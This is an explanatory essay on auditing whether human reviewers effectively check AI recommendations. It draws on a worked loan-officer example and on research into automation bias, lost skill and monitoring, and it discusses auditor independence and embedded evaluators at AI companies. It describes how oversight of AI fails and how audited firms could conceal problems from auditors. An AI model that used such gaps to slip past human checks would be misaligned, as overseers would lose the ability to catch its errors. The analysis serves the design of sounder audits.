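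In this example, officers would miss 230 of the AI's 500 errors if they worked without its recommendation, and they miss 300 with it on the screen. So of the 250 misses beyond what simple multiplication predicts, 180 come from shared difficulty and 70 from the influence of the AI's answer. An auditor could measure this split by giving some officers the files the AI got wrong without showing them its answer. Hunter and colleagues propose this comparison for detecting over-reliance. The result would help the lender decide what to fix, since hiding the recommendation until the officer has decided could prevent at most 70 of the misses, while better scans might prevent many more.

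### Where people look

The AI's answer can affect a reviewer before they consciously agree or disagree with it. *An additional set of eyes*, in Healthcare in Europe, describes a study in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer, while a camera tracked their eyes. According to a summary on cancer.fr, the radiologists looked directly at 9.5% of the breast area with AI support and 11.1% without it. They spent 5.4 seconds on the region of a lesion with AI support and 4.4 seconds without it. Each reading still took about half a minute, and their overall accuracy improved with AI support.

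Looking mostly at the area the AI has marked is a good use of half a minute if the mark is in the right place. But if the AI has missed a cancer, the cancer may be in the part of the breast that radiologists now look at less. Their average performance over all the images can rise even if they do worse on the few where the AI fails, which are the images where a hospital most needs a human check.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in tasks that resemble the oversight of AI. The study collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people across eight sets of tasks. With the AI assistance it tested, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. People and models made different enough mistakes that combining their judgements could have improved accuracy considerably, but the methods tested did little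 better, on average, than the better of the two alone.

Working alone, the lender's officers would get 1,000 of the 10,000 files wrong. With the AI, they get 400 wrong: 300 missed errors and 100 false overrides. The lender could truthfully announce that AI had cut its officers' mistakes by 60%, but on the 500 files that the AI got wrong, they make more mistakes than they would without it.

### Adaptation

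People also adjust their effort to how good they think a system is. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua (2022) in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

If the lender's supplier reduces the AI's errors from 500 a year to 400, and the officers respond by missing 75% of them instead of 60%, the number of wrongful refusals stays at 300. A benchmark would correctly show that the AI had improved, but applicants would gain nothing. Adaptation by the officers can cancel a modest improvement like this one, but not a very large one. If the supplier cut the errors to 250, wrongful refusals would fall even if the officers caught none of the errors.

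The result of a test can depend on when it is run. In the first week with a new version, loan officers may still check it as carefully as they checked the old one, and their catch rate may fall only after a few months of good recommendations. Experience can also improve the catch rate. The programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues caught more silent defects in the second round, after seeing their results from the first. Officers seldom get such feedback, so they have less chance to learn where the AI goes wrong.

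### Loss of skill

An officer who rarely decides a file alone may gradually become worse at it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but still did some examinations without it. A study by Budzyń and colleagues, reviewed by Zhou (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, compared unaided examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after.

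Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. Zhou notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do much of the looking. The patients in the two periods also differed, although the later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, and this should have raised the detection rate slightly. But the number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, and doctors found eight cancers afterwards compared with six before. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over an average of 28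 years, so the doctors may have kept the skill and looked less hard on days without the AI.

By contrast, a Japanese study found that doctors' detection of adenomas without AI did not decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) followed one centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. The analysis covered 53 doctors and 4,712 examinations, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas continued to improve, and the others showed no significant change.

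*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the journal, points out that in the same data, the examinations without AI found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. It suggests that the AI draws attention to trivial growths at the expense of serious ones. The study did not assign patients at random, and more people with cancer may have ended up in the rooms without AI, so the letter's title is too confident in stating that the AI makes doctors find fewer invasive cancers. But the suggestion matters to an auditor because, if it is right, the usual measure of quality, the share of examinations that find an adenoma, would rise while the examinations got worse.

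For the lender, fading skill would matter even if the AI never broke down, because officers need to be able to judge a file themselves to notice that a recommendation is wrong. The auditor could have officers decide some files without a recommendation each year and compare the results. The auditor would need about 680 files each year, roughly the size of the Polish groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the officers' error rate from 10% to 15%. New recruits who have only ever worked with the AI need a different comparison, because they may never have learned to assess a file without it and have no earlier unaided results.

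### People who know they are in a study

All these effects are difficult to observe without disturbing them. People often change their behaviour when they know someone is studying it, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. The size of the change is hard to predict. McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne reviewed the evidence in 2014 and concluded that researchers needed new concepts to study the effect.

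Loan officers may behave differently when an auditor is present. This problem is manageable when testing the AI alone, because it gives the same answer either way. But if officers who missed 60% of errors in ordinary work missed only 45% during the audit, the auditor would report 225 wrongful refusals a year when there were 300. Covert tests and well-spaced seeded errors reduce the problem, but an auditor who wants to know where officers look, or why they accepted a recommendation, usually has to watch them or ask.

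One remedy is to tell participants about the study but not its exact purpose. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people would copy an AI's racial bias when choosing job applicants. They told participants only that the study compared AI recommendations with human ones and checked whether the AI saved time. They also added an unqualified applicant of another race to each set, which made the racial comparison less obvious, and explained everything at the end. An auditor could similarly tell officers that a test concerns the new approval screen without mentioning the payslips.

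### Two hiring experiments with opposite results

That experiment involved 528 people in the United States and 1,526 decisions. For each decision, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two of the four qualified applicants were White, and the other two were both Asian, both Black or both Hispanic. The résumés were of similar quality. Participants made one decision without AI and three with recommendations from a simulated system whose bias the researchers controlled.

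Participants chose White and non-White applicants at about the same rate when they had no AI or an even-handed one. When the AI recommended only White or only non-White applicants for well-paid jobs, participants favoured the recommended group about 90% of the time. When the bias was milder, their choices closely matched the AI's rate of preference. Even people who called the recommendations poor or unimportant shifted towards them in some conditions, so an auditor could not have discovered the effect by asking them.

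For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), European Commission researchers Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a simple task. Job applicants had added up numbers for five minutes, and loan applicants had decided how much of an investment's proceeds to return to the lender. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done more sums or returned more money.

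The researchers randomly gave participants no AI, a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, or a "fair" AI that ignored both. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. But even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one, although the researchers had told them that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

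Even weak influence changed who got the job or the loan. Without AI, participants somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI, which strongly favoured men, it became a bias against women. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. But their analysis shows that these preferences influenced decisions about as much with either AI as without one, so the AI neither restrained people's biases nor made them worse. In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends that organisations stop relying on individual overseers and instead monitor the results of the whole process.

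People copied the AI almost exactly in Wilson and colleagues' experiment and largely ignored it in the Commission's. Wilson and colleagues paid members of the public a flat fee to choose between applicants of nearly equal merit, so the AI's recommendation was one of the few reasons to prefer one applicant over another. The Commission's participants were professionals with money at stake, and they could see clear differences in income, education and interview scores. Any of these differences between the studies could explain the contrasting results. The lender's officers have training similar to that of the Commission's bankers but, like Wilson's participants, get no bonus for being right, so an auditor could not safely predict their behaviour from either study.

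Both experiments also illustrate a harm that a catch rate cannot measure. When two applicants are equally good, choosing either one is not an error, so discrimination appears only in the pattern across many choices. To find it, the lender's auditor would have to compare how officers treated similar borderline applicants from different groups.

### The same device in different hospitals

The same AI product can produce different results in different workplaces. At Stanford, where Zhou works, doctors tried a colonoscopy AI called GI Genius for three months. They found adenomas in 40.1% of examinations with it and 41.8% without it, and the unit stopped using it. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a much larger study of the same device in American veterans' hospitals. The detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% in 42 hospitals that received the device,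 and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% in 97 that did not.

The Stanford trial was small enough that its confidence interval includes a benefit as large as the one in the veterans' hospitals, so the two results don't show that the device suits veterans' hospitals but not Stanford. Testing locally protects an organisation from relying on someone else's result, but a test that is too small may lead it to discard something useful.

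The doctors' own impressions were not much help. In a survey of those who had the device, 40% thought it had made no difference to how many adenomas they found.

In the Polish study, detection without the AI fell at all four centres, but by very different amounts, according to The Hospitalist. An auditor who visited only the centre with the smallest fall might have seen little cause for concern.

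### Averages over hundreds of experiments

If single studies disagree, an average over many of them might give an auditor a starting point. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It compared people working with AI against people alone, and against whichever was better of the person or the AI alone. It expressed each difference as a number of standard deviations, which lets researchers combine studies with different scoring systems.

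On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse. In one set of experiments, two tasks used the same screen and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People sorting photographs of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to distrust the AI.

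The average changed over time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall gain or loss against the better of the two. Most of the AI systems in the analysis were also an older type that classifies or predicts rather than writing text.

In October 2026 the same researchers published a follow-up on generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and combined 1,955 results from 420 papers. Again, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35. Results varied a great deal between studies, and the researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

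Only 171 of the 1,955 results came with a measurement of the AI working alone. The rest can show that AI helps people, but not that people help the AI, which is what an organisation claims when it calls its reviewer a safeguard. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial with 50 doctors, published in 2024. Doctors who could use a chatbot scored 76% on written diagnostic cases, and those who could not scored 74%, a difference that chance could explain. The chatbot alone scored 16 percentage points more than the doctors without it. Without the chatbot-only score, the chatbot would have looked almost useless. A hospital that saw only that score might have expected a large improvement that its doctors would not have delivered.

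Written cases are also easier to study than patients. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials of such tools have used fixed descriptions or structured tasks, where nobody has to draw out the relevant facts in conversation.

The lender's arrangement is a success by the standard of these analyses, because its officers and AI together are wrong on 4% of files, compared with 10% for the officers alone and 5% for the AI alone. But the officers still miss 60% of the AI's errors, so an arrangement can perform well on average and still be a weak safeguard.

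### The MASAI trial

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening shows that researchers can test a person and an AI together on a large scale. In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening or to screening in which an AI first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

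The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Some of these are cancers that screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports final rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it.

That is 12% fewer, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the new arrangement as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase, which they did. They could not show that it reduced interval cancers, because chance could easily produce the difference between 82 and 93 cases. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* is nonetheless headlined "Fewer missed cancer cases", which fits the raw counts. The evidence is better for sensitivity, the share of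 all cancers that screening found, which was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. In both groups, 98.5% of healthy women got a clear result. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do with AI.

The trial avoided most of the difficulties described above by measuring the radiologists and the AI together. If the AI changed where radiologists looked, or if both failed on the same dense tissue, the effect was included in the number of cancers found. The radiologists worked in a real screening programme over 20 months, which gave them time to adapt. But the trial could not show how often a radiologist caught a cancer to which the AI had given a low score. A hospital could use the result to support a claim that the whole arrangement is safe, but not that its radiologists are an effective check on the AI.

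*AutoAnalysis* found that arrangements dividing the work between people and AI tended to do better than others, but warns that this comparison does not establish a cause. It also tested an arrangement in which the AI decided how many people should look.

### Measuring the gain in safety

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, proposes that tests of AI agents should similarly measure how much safer an arrangement becomes when the AI is added. The paper responds to a laboratory safety benchmark whose developers judged current models unsafe because none identified more than 70% of hazards. Radpour argues that a model that notices 70% of hazards could still help a researcher who notices 80%. If the two miss hazards independently, only 20% × 30% = 6% of hazards go unnoticed by both.

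This is the same multiplication that predicted 50 wrongful refusals at the lender instead of 300. If the researcher misses 20% of hazards and the AI misses 30%, together they could miss anywhere from zero to 20%, depending on how many of the same hazards they both miss. At 20%, the AI would add nothing. The researcher also has to act on the AI's warnings. If they acted on only half of them, the pair would miss 13% of hazards even with independent errors. Radpour recognises both conditions and wants future tests to measure them, but the paper's table of safety gains assumes that both hold.

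The question is still a good one for an audit, and the answer depends on the order of work. An AI that checks a person's finished decision cannot have influenced it, so the two will fail together mainly on files that are hard for both. At the lender, the AI goes first, so its influence on the person is another cause of joint failures.

### Cost and the pace of replacement

MASAI took a long time. Women joined between April 2021 and December 2022, and the researchers then had to follow each of them for two years to see whether interval cancers appeared. The trial needed more than 100,000 women because fewer than two in every 1,000 have an interval cancer.

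The lender could learn how well its own arrangement works much faster, because its AI is wrong on one file in 20 and the lender can usually determine the right answer from its rules the same day. To find out whether review improves on the AI alone, the auditor needs to examine only the 300 overrides, since officers don't change the result on any other file. At ten minutes each, that takes 50 hours. With 200 correct overrides and 100 false ones, review results in 100 fewer wrong decisions a year than the AI alone.

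Comparing officers who have the AI with officers who do not requires a small trial. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 4% and 10%, the auditor needs about 280 files in each group, or 93 hours of re-checking. The auditor would need more files if results varied a lot between officers. As with any test that hides the recommendation, the files would have to include some that the AI would approve.

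Speed matters because suppliers keep replacing the systems that researchers test. A supplier that updated its AI every month would have released about 44 versions between MASAI's first screening and the end of its last follow-up. The trial with 50 doctors tested GPT-4, which much stronger models have since replaced. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, the eye-tracking study tested version 2.1.0 of Transpara. Vaccaro and colleagues designed their newer analysis to update itself for this reason, but it can include an experiment only after a journal or conference has accepted it.

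Officers may check a better version less, so the lender could repeat its 50-hour review of overrides and a short seeded test after each major update. A screening programme cannot wait two years after every update to count interval cancers, so it would have to rely on something it can count sooner, such as the number of cancers found at screening, and check from time to time that this is still correlated with the number missed. The dispute over the Japanese colonoscopies is about whether an early count of this kind reflects the later outcome. The AI increased the number of small growths that doctors found, but nobody yet knows whether it prevented any cancers.

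## Independence, access and what the report can conclude

Reviewing the lender's 300 overrides takes 50 hours if the lender hands over the files and the auditor can be sure there were only 300. The lender usually pays for those hours. These arrangements, as well as the tests, affect how much readers can rely on the report.

### What the auditor has to see

The auditor needs a record of what the officer saw when making the decision, because a policy document won't show whether the payslip was visible. The table lists the main evidence and who usually holds it when the lender has bought its AI from a software company.

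| Evidence | Why the auditor needs it | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Dated versions of the AI, its settings and the approval screen | To reconstruct what an officer could have noticed | Provider |
| A log of what each officer saw, opened and changed | To check that reviews took place as described | Provider and deployer, in separate parts |
| Original applications and payslips | To decide files afresh | Deployer |
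| Rotas, file counts and officers' other duties | To work out how much time each file got | Deployer |
| Known faults and earlier test results, including bad ones | To plant realistic errors | Provider for the AI, deployer for the officers |
| Interviews with officers and designers | To find habits and workarounds that no log records | Both |
| Permission to put invented applicants in the live queue | To measure the catch rate in ordinary work | Deployer, with technical help from the provider |

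Suppose the software has a compact view that hides supporting documents behind a menu. The supplier knows this but doesn't know which officers use the view. The lender could find that out, but may not know that the view hides anything. An auditor who questioned only the supplier or only the lender could miss the reason for half the errors.

Logs may also be deleted before the audit. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, so a deployer that kept them only that long would have deleted January's logs before a December audit. Before signing the software contract, the lender can negotiate longer storage, notice of every update, a test copy of the system and the auditor's right to question the supplier's staff. A small lender may not have the bargaining power to get all of these terms, and the auditor's report should then name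 the missing evidence.

The auditor should choose whom to interview and speak to them without their managers present. Officers who often override the system are worth interviewing, as are former staff.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors of AI developers to have access to model internals, training processes, governance records and staff, in proportion to the scope of the audit. To protect secrets, they suggest letting a few members of the audit team read sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The lender's supplier could share its list of known faults in the same way. The lender's auditor would seldom need the model's internals, because the audit concerns what officers do with the model's errors.

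### Monitoring officers and their privacy

An auditor could learn a great deal from recordings of officers' screens and keystrokes, but making them is also surveillance of people at work. In December 2023 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Amazon's French warehouse business €32 million over its monitoring of staff. One of the measures it objected to flagged workers who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. An auditor would want a very similar measure to find officers who sign files without reading them. Amazon disputed the CNIL's decision.

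An audit can be much less intrusive than permanent monitoring. The auditor can collect detailed records for a few sample weeks, replace officers' names with codes, and give the lender results only for the whole team. Codes offer little protection in a team of six, where anyone with the rota could work out who was who. The auditor and the lender should therefore agree beforehand on what happens if the records show one officer signing forty files in a minute. The auditor could report the pattern without the officer's code. The lender then couldn't retrain that officer, but the others would have less reason to change their behaviour during the audit.

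More intrusive methods, such as eye tracking, are better kept for volunteers working in a test copy of the system.

### How much the auditor takes on trust

Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels describe how much an audit relies on the audited company's word. They designed the levels for developers of the most capable AI systems, and the last column of the table adapts them to the lender.

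| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Status in January 2026 | Rough equivalent at the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of the information the company provides; conclusions mainly concern one system | The best existing practice, and the proposed baseline | The auditor reads a log and files that the lender selected |
| AAL-2 | Less of what the company states, because the auditor sees more non-public information and examines the organisation more broadly | A near-term goal for the leading developers | The auditor draws the files, tests the log, interviews officers and plants errors |
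| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions about any of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible | The auditor also checks the supplier's updates and records directly |
| AAL-4 | Nothing that could hide a materially significant deception | Not yet feasible | The auditor also rules out deleted files and warnings to officers about tests |

An audit of human review that relies on policies, training records and an exported log is at about the first level. At that level, a lender could choose the files its best officer had reviewed. An audit that includes seeded errors and a random sample chosen by the auditor is close to the second level, which is a reasonable aim for a claim about the review's effect.

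Ruling out deception is harder. A lender could delete some wrongful refusals before the auditor counts them. The auditor might detect this by comparing the number of applications with a credit bureau's record of the lender's credit checks. But no outside organisation records whether a manager told the officers that a test had begun. The auditor can reduce the risk of a tip-off by telling as few people as possible about the test, but can't eliminate it.

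### Who pays the auditor

The lender chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm next year. An auditor who finds a catch rate of 40% when the lender promised 80% may lose a client. This could affect the result even if nobody lies, because the auditor could accept a narrower scope or plant easier errors.

The best-known example comes from accounting, where Arthur Andersen earned $25 million in 2000 for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work, including consulting. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors of listed companies from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It also required the partners who lead an audit to rotate every five years and put a committee of independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor, although the audited company still pays the fee.

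*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants they audited reduced their emissions. Because the experiment changed several things together, it can't show which mattered most.

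Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They also want auditors to disclose financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when people move between the industry and audit firms. An accreditation programme would set standards for auditors, and a body modelled on the PCAOB could hold them to account.

They also propose standard contract terms that would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Suppose the lender promises a catch rate of 50% and its officers' true rate is 45%. A test with 93 seeded errors would still show a catch rate of at least 50% about one time in six. If the lender commissioned three such tests and published only the best, it would have a 42% chance of appearing to keep its promise, even if all three auditors were honest. A public register that listed each audit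 before it started would reveal that two reports were missing.

Having the report's users pay would not always help. An investor negotiating to buy the lender's loans would benefit from an unfavorable report, because it could lower the price. Random assignment and a central pool avoid both problems, but somebody has to run the pool, and a lender is unlikely to join one unless a regulator or a large buyer of loans insists.

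### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA, and OpenAI's president, joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The two-page document covers companies that train and deploy the most capable models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

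1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that the controls operate as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with the problems they find.

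The first three layers resemble the three lines of defence in large companies, and the fourth gives the outside assessor a committee to report to besides the managers who run the controls. At the lender, this committee could learn that officers miss 60% of errors even if the loan department preferred not to disclose it.

In the third layer, "working" could refer to operation or to effect, so an assessor could choose the easier reading. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, so the organisations under audit may write the criteria. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord is voluntary, and Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

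Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord does not define independence, say who is qualified to assess a company, or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's controls, agrees to a narrow scope and then reports favourably on them. Customers could mistake the result for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, defined criteria and independent checks on the quality of assessments.

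Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain if the rules required accreditation. Another working auditor acknowledges this interest in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that a credible market would also protect careful auditors from cheaper and less careful competitors. The criticism is still correct, because a promise of independent assessment can't be tested until someone defines "independent". But strict qualifications could exclude research groups that understand AI models well but have never worked as accountants, and Desai accepts that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each have skills the other lacks.

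### Evaluators inside AI companies

Two of the signatories soon gave outsiders much deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR staff have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to remove certain sensitive information. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

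The first results, which METR published on 5 November, show how much such a right can matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the confidential details could help competitors speed up their own work. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

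The evaluators could disagree with the company publicly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers of the first report have to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers of a financial audit can't see the auditor's working papers either, but PCAOB inspectors can. METR has no equivalent inspector, which is a good argument for the supervisory body that Brundage and colleagues propose.

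OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR and three other organisations that test or study AI models: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Even a short delay can make a report much less useful if the company replaces the model in the meantime.

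*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, September 2026) argues that METR could not be an effective check because it has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The post quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at an audited company would ordinarily have a conflict of interest. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally, but these criteria would not cover friendships.

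Commercial ties can be a problem too. Anthropic has a partnership with the consultancy Accenture, another of its evaluators, to bring its AI to business customers. Desai wants assessors to disclose this kind of relationship, though it doesn't show that Accenture's assessments are biased.

Social ties are hard to avoid while few people have the necessary expertise, and METR's published disagreement suggests that these ties have not stopped it from dissenting. The objection about authority is more serious. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside some banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, while a company in a voluntary arrangement can choose whom to admit. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model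 to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said that nobody should consider its work on GPT-4 or Claude an audit, because it had consisted of informal pilots. The Accord accepts either an auditor or an evaluator, so a company could satisfy it with a useful study that gives no opinion on whether a particular control meets a particular standard.

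### Four forms of opinion

Accountants have four standard forms of opinion, which apply equally well to a claim about human review.

| Opinion | When the auditor gives it | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The evidence supports the claim in all material respects | Officers opened every document on 99.4% of files, against a promised 99% |
| Qualified | The claim holds except for a material problem with limited effects | The claim holds except at one branch, where officers could not open scanned payslips |
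| Adverse | The claim is wrong, and the problem is so widespread that an exception would not be enough | Officers caught 40% of errors, against a promised 80% |
| Disclaimer | The auditor could not get enough evidence, and the gap could matter throughout | The lender refused to let anyone re-review accepted files |

A problem is material if it could reasonably change the decisions of people who rely on the report. An auditor can also give a qualified opinion when the gap in evidence is limited, for example if the lender lost one week's logs.

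A disclaimer may look neutral, which gives a lender that expects bad results a reason to withhold evidence. The accountants' standard ISAE 3000 limits this tactic. If the client's proposed terms would restrict the work so much that the auditor expects to issue a disclaimer, the auditor must turn down the engagement unless the law requires the audit. Before starting, the lender's auditor should therefore get written permission to seed errors and to have accepted files reviewed a second time.

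### The lender's opinion

Suppose the lender ignored the illustrative 50% target and promised investors a catch rate of 80%. The auditor searches the log for all 10,000 recommendations, having first checked that the log is accurate, and finds 62 lapses. The auditor also re-reviews all 300 overrides and a random 700 of the 9,700 accepted recommendations. Since the lender made separate claims about presence, operation and effect, the auditor can give a separate opinion on each:

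> The lender claims that in 2026 its officers corrected at least 80% of the AI's wrong recommendations to decline. In our opinion, this claim is materially wrong. We estimate that officers corrected 40% (95% confidence interval 30% to 51%). About 300 applicants who qualified under the lender's rules did not get a loan. The lender also claims that trained officers had the full application, all supporting documents and an override they could use without anyone's consent, and that officers opened every document and wrote a reason on at least 99% of files before the applicant heard of the refusal. In our opinion, both of these claims are correct in all material respects. We found lapses in opening documents or writing reasons on 62 of 10,000 files. These opinions concern version 4 of the AI, the approval screen in use throughout 2026, and the 20 officers who reviewed recommendations that year.

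The adverse opinion comes first because it matters most to applicants and investors. If it came last, the lender could more easily quote the two favourable paragraphs and leave it out.

The result holds even if the second reviewer made some mistakes. The officers correctly overrode 200 recommendations, so a catch rate of 80% would leave only 50 errors among the 9,700 accepted files, or about four in a sample of 700, but the auditor found 22. Even if the second reviewer had wrongly faulted seven of those, the catch rate would be about 49%.

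If the lender had promised only 50%, the same evidence would be inconclusive, because the confidence interval runs just past that figure. To have an 80% chance of showing that officers fell short, the auditor would need to review about 1,700 accepted files instead of 700, which would take another 167 hours. If the lender refused to allow the extra work, the auditor would have to disclaim an opinion on the catch rate. Officers exceeded the lender's limit on false overrides by only five files, and an auditor could reasonably decide that this is immaterial because it would not change an investor's mind.

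### When the findings expire

The opinion on 2026 will remain true of that year, but it will eventually stop being a reason to expect the same results from the lender. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI developer can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, adds that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so repeating last year's test may not be enough.

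METR (2026) is an example of an opinion tied to a particular version of a report. METR published an original and an updated review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, with an appendix on how the two reviews differed. The update accounted for changes that Anthropic was expected to make to the public report. METR promised another review if any changes in the final text materially affected its opinions.

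The lender's auditor could list the events that end each conclusion. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Event | Threshold | Conclusions that lapse |
|---|---|---|
| New model | An update changes the recommendation on more than 1% of a stored set of old applications | Effect |
| New interface | Any change to what officers see or must do before signing | Presence, operation and effect |
| Higher workload | Files per officer rise by 25% for a month | Operation and effect |
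| New staff | More than a quarter of the officers have joined since the test | Presence, until the auditor checks their training, and effect |
| New lending rules | A change alters which applicants qualify | Effect, because "wrong" now has a different meaning |

When the model is replaced, the officers' training certificates remain valid, so the auditor doesn't have to repeat the whole audit. But the conclusion about the effect of their review no longer applies, even if the new model is more accurate, because officers may check its recommendations less carefully.

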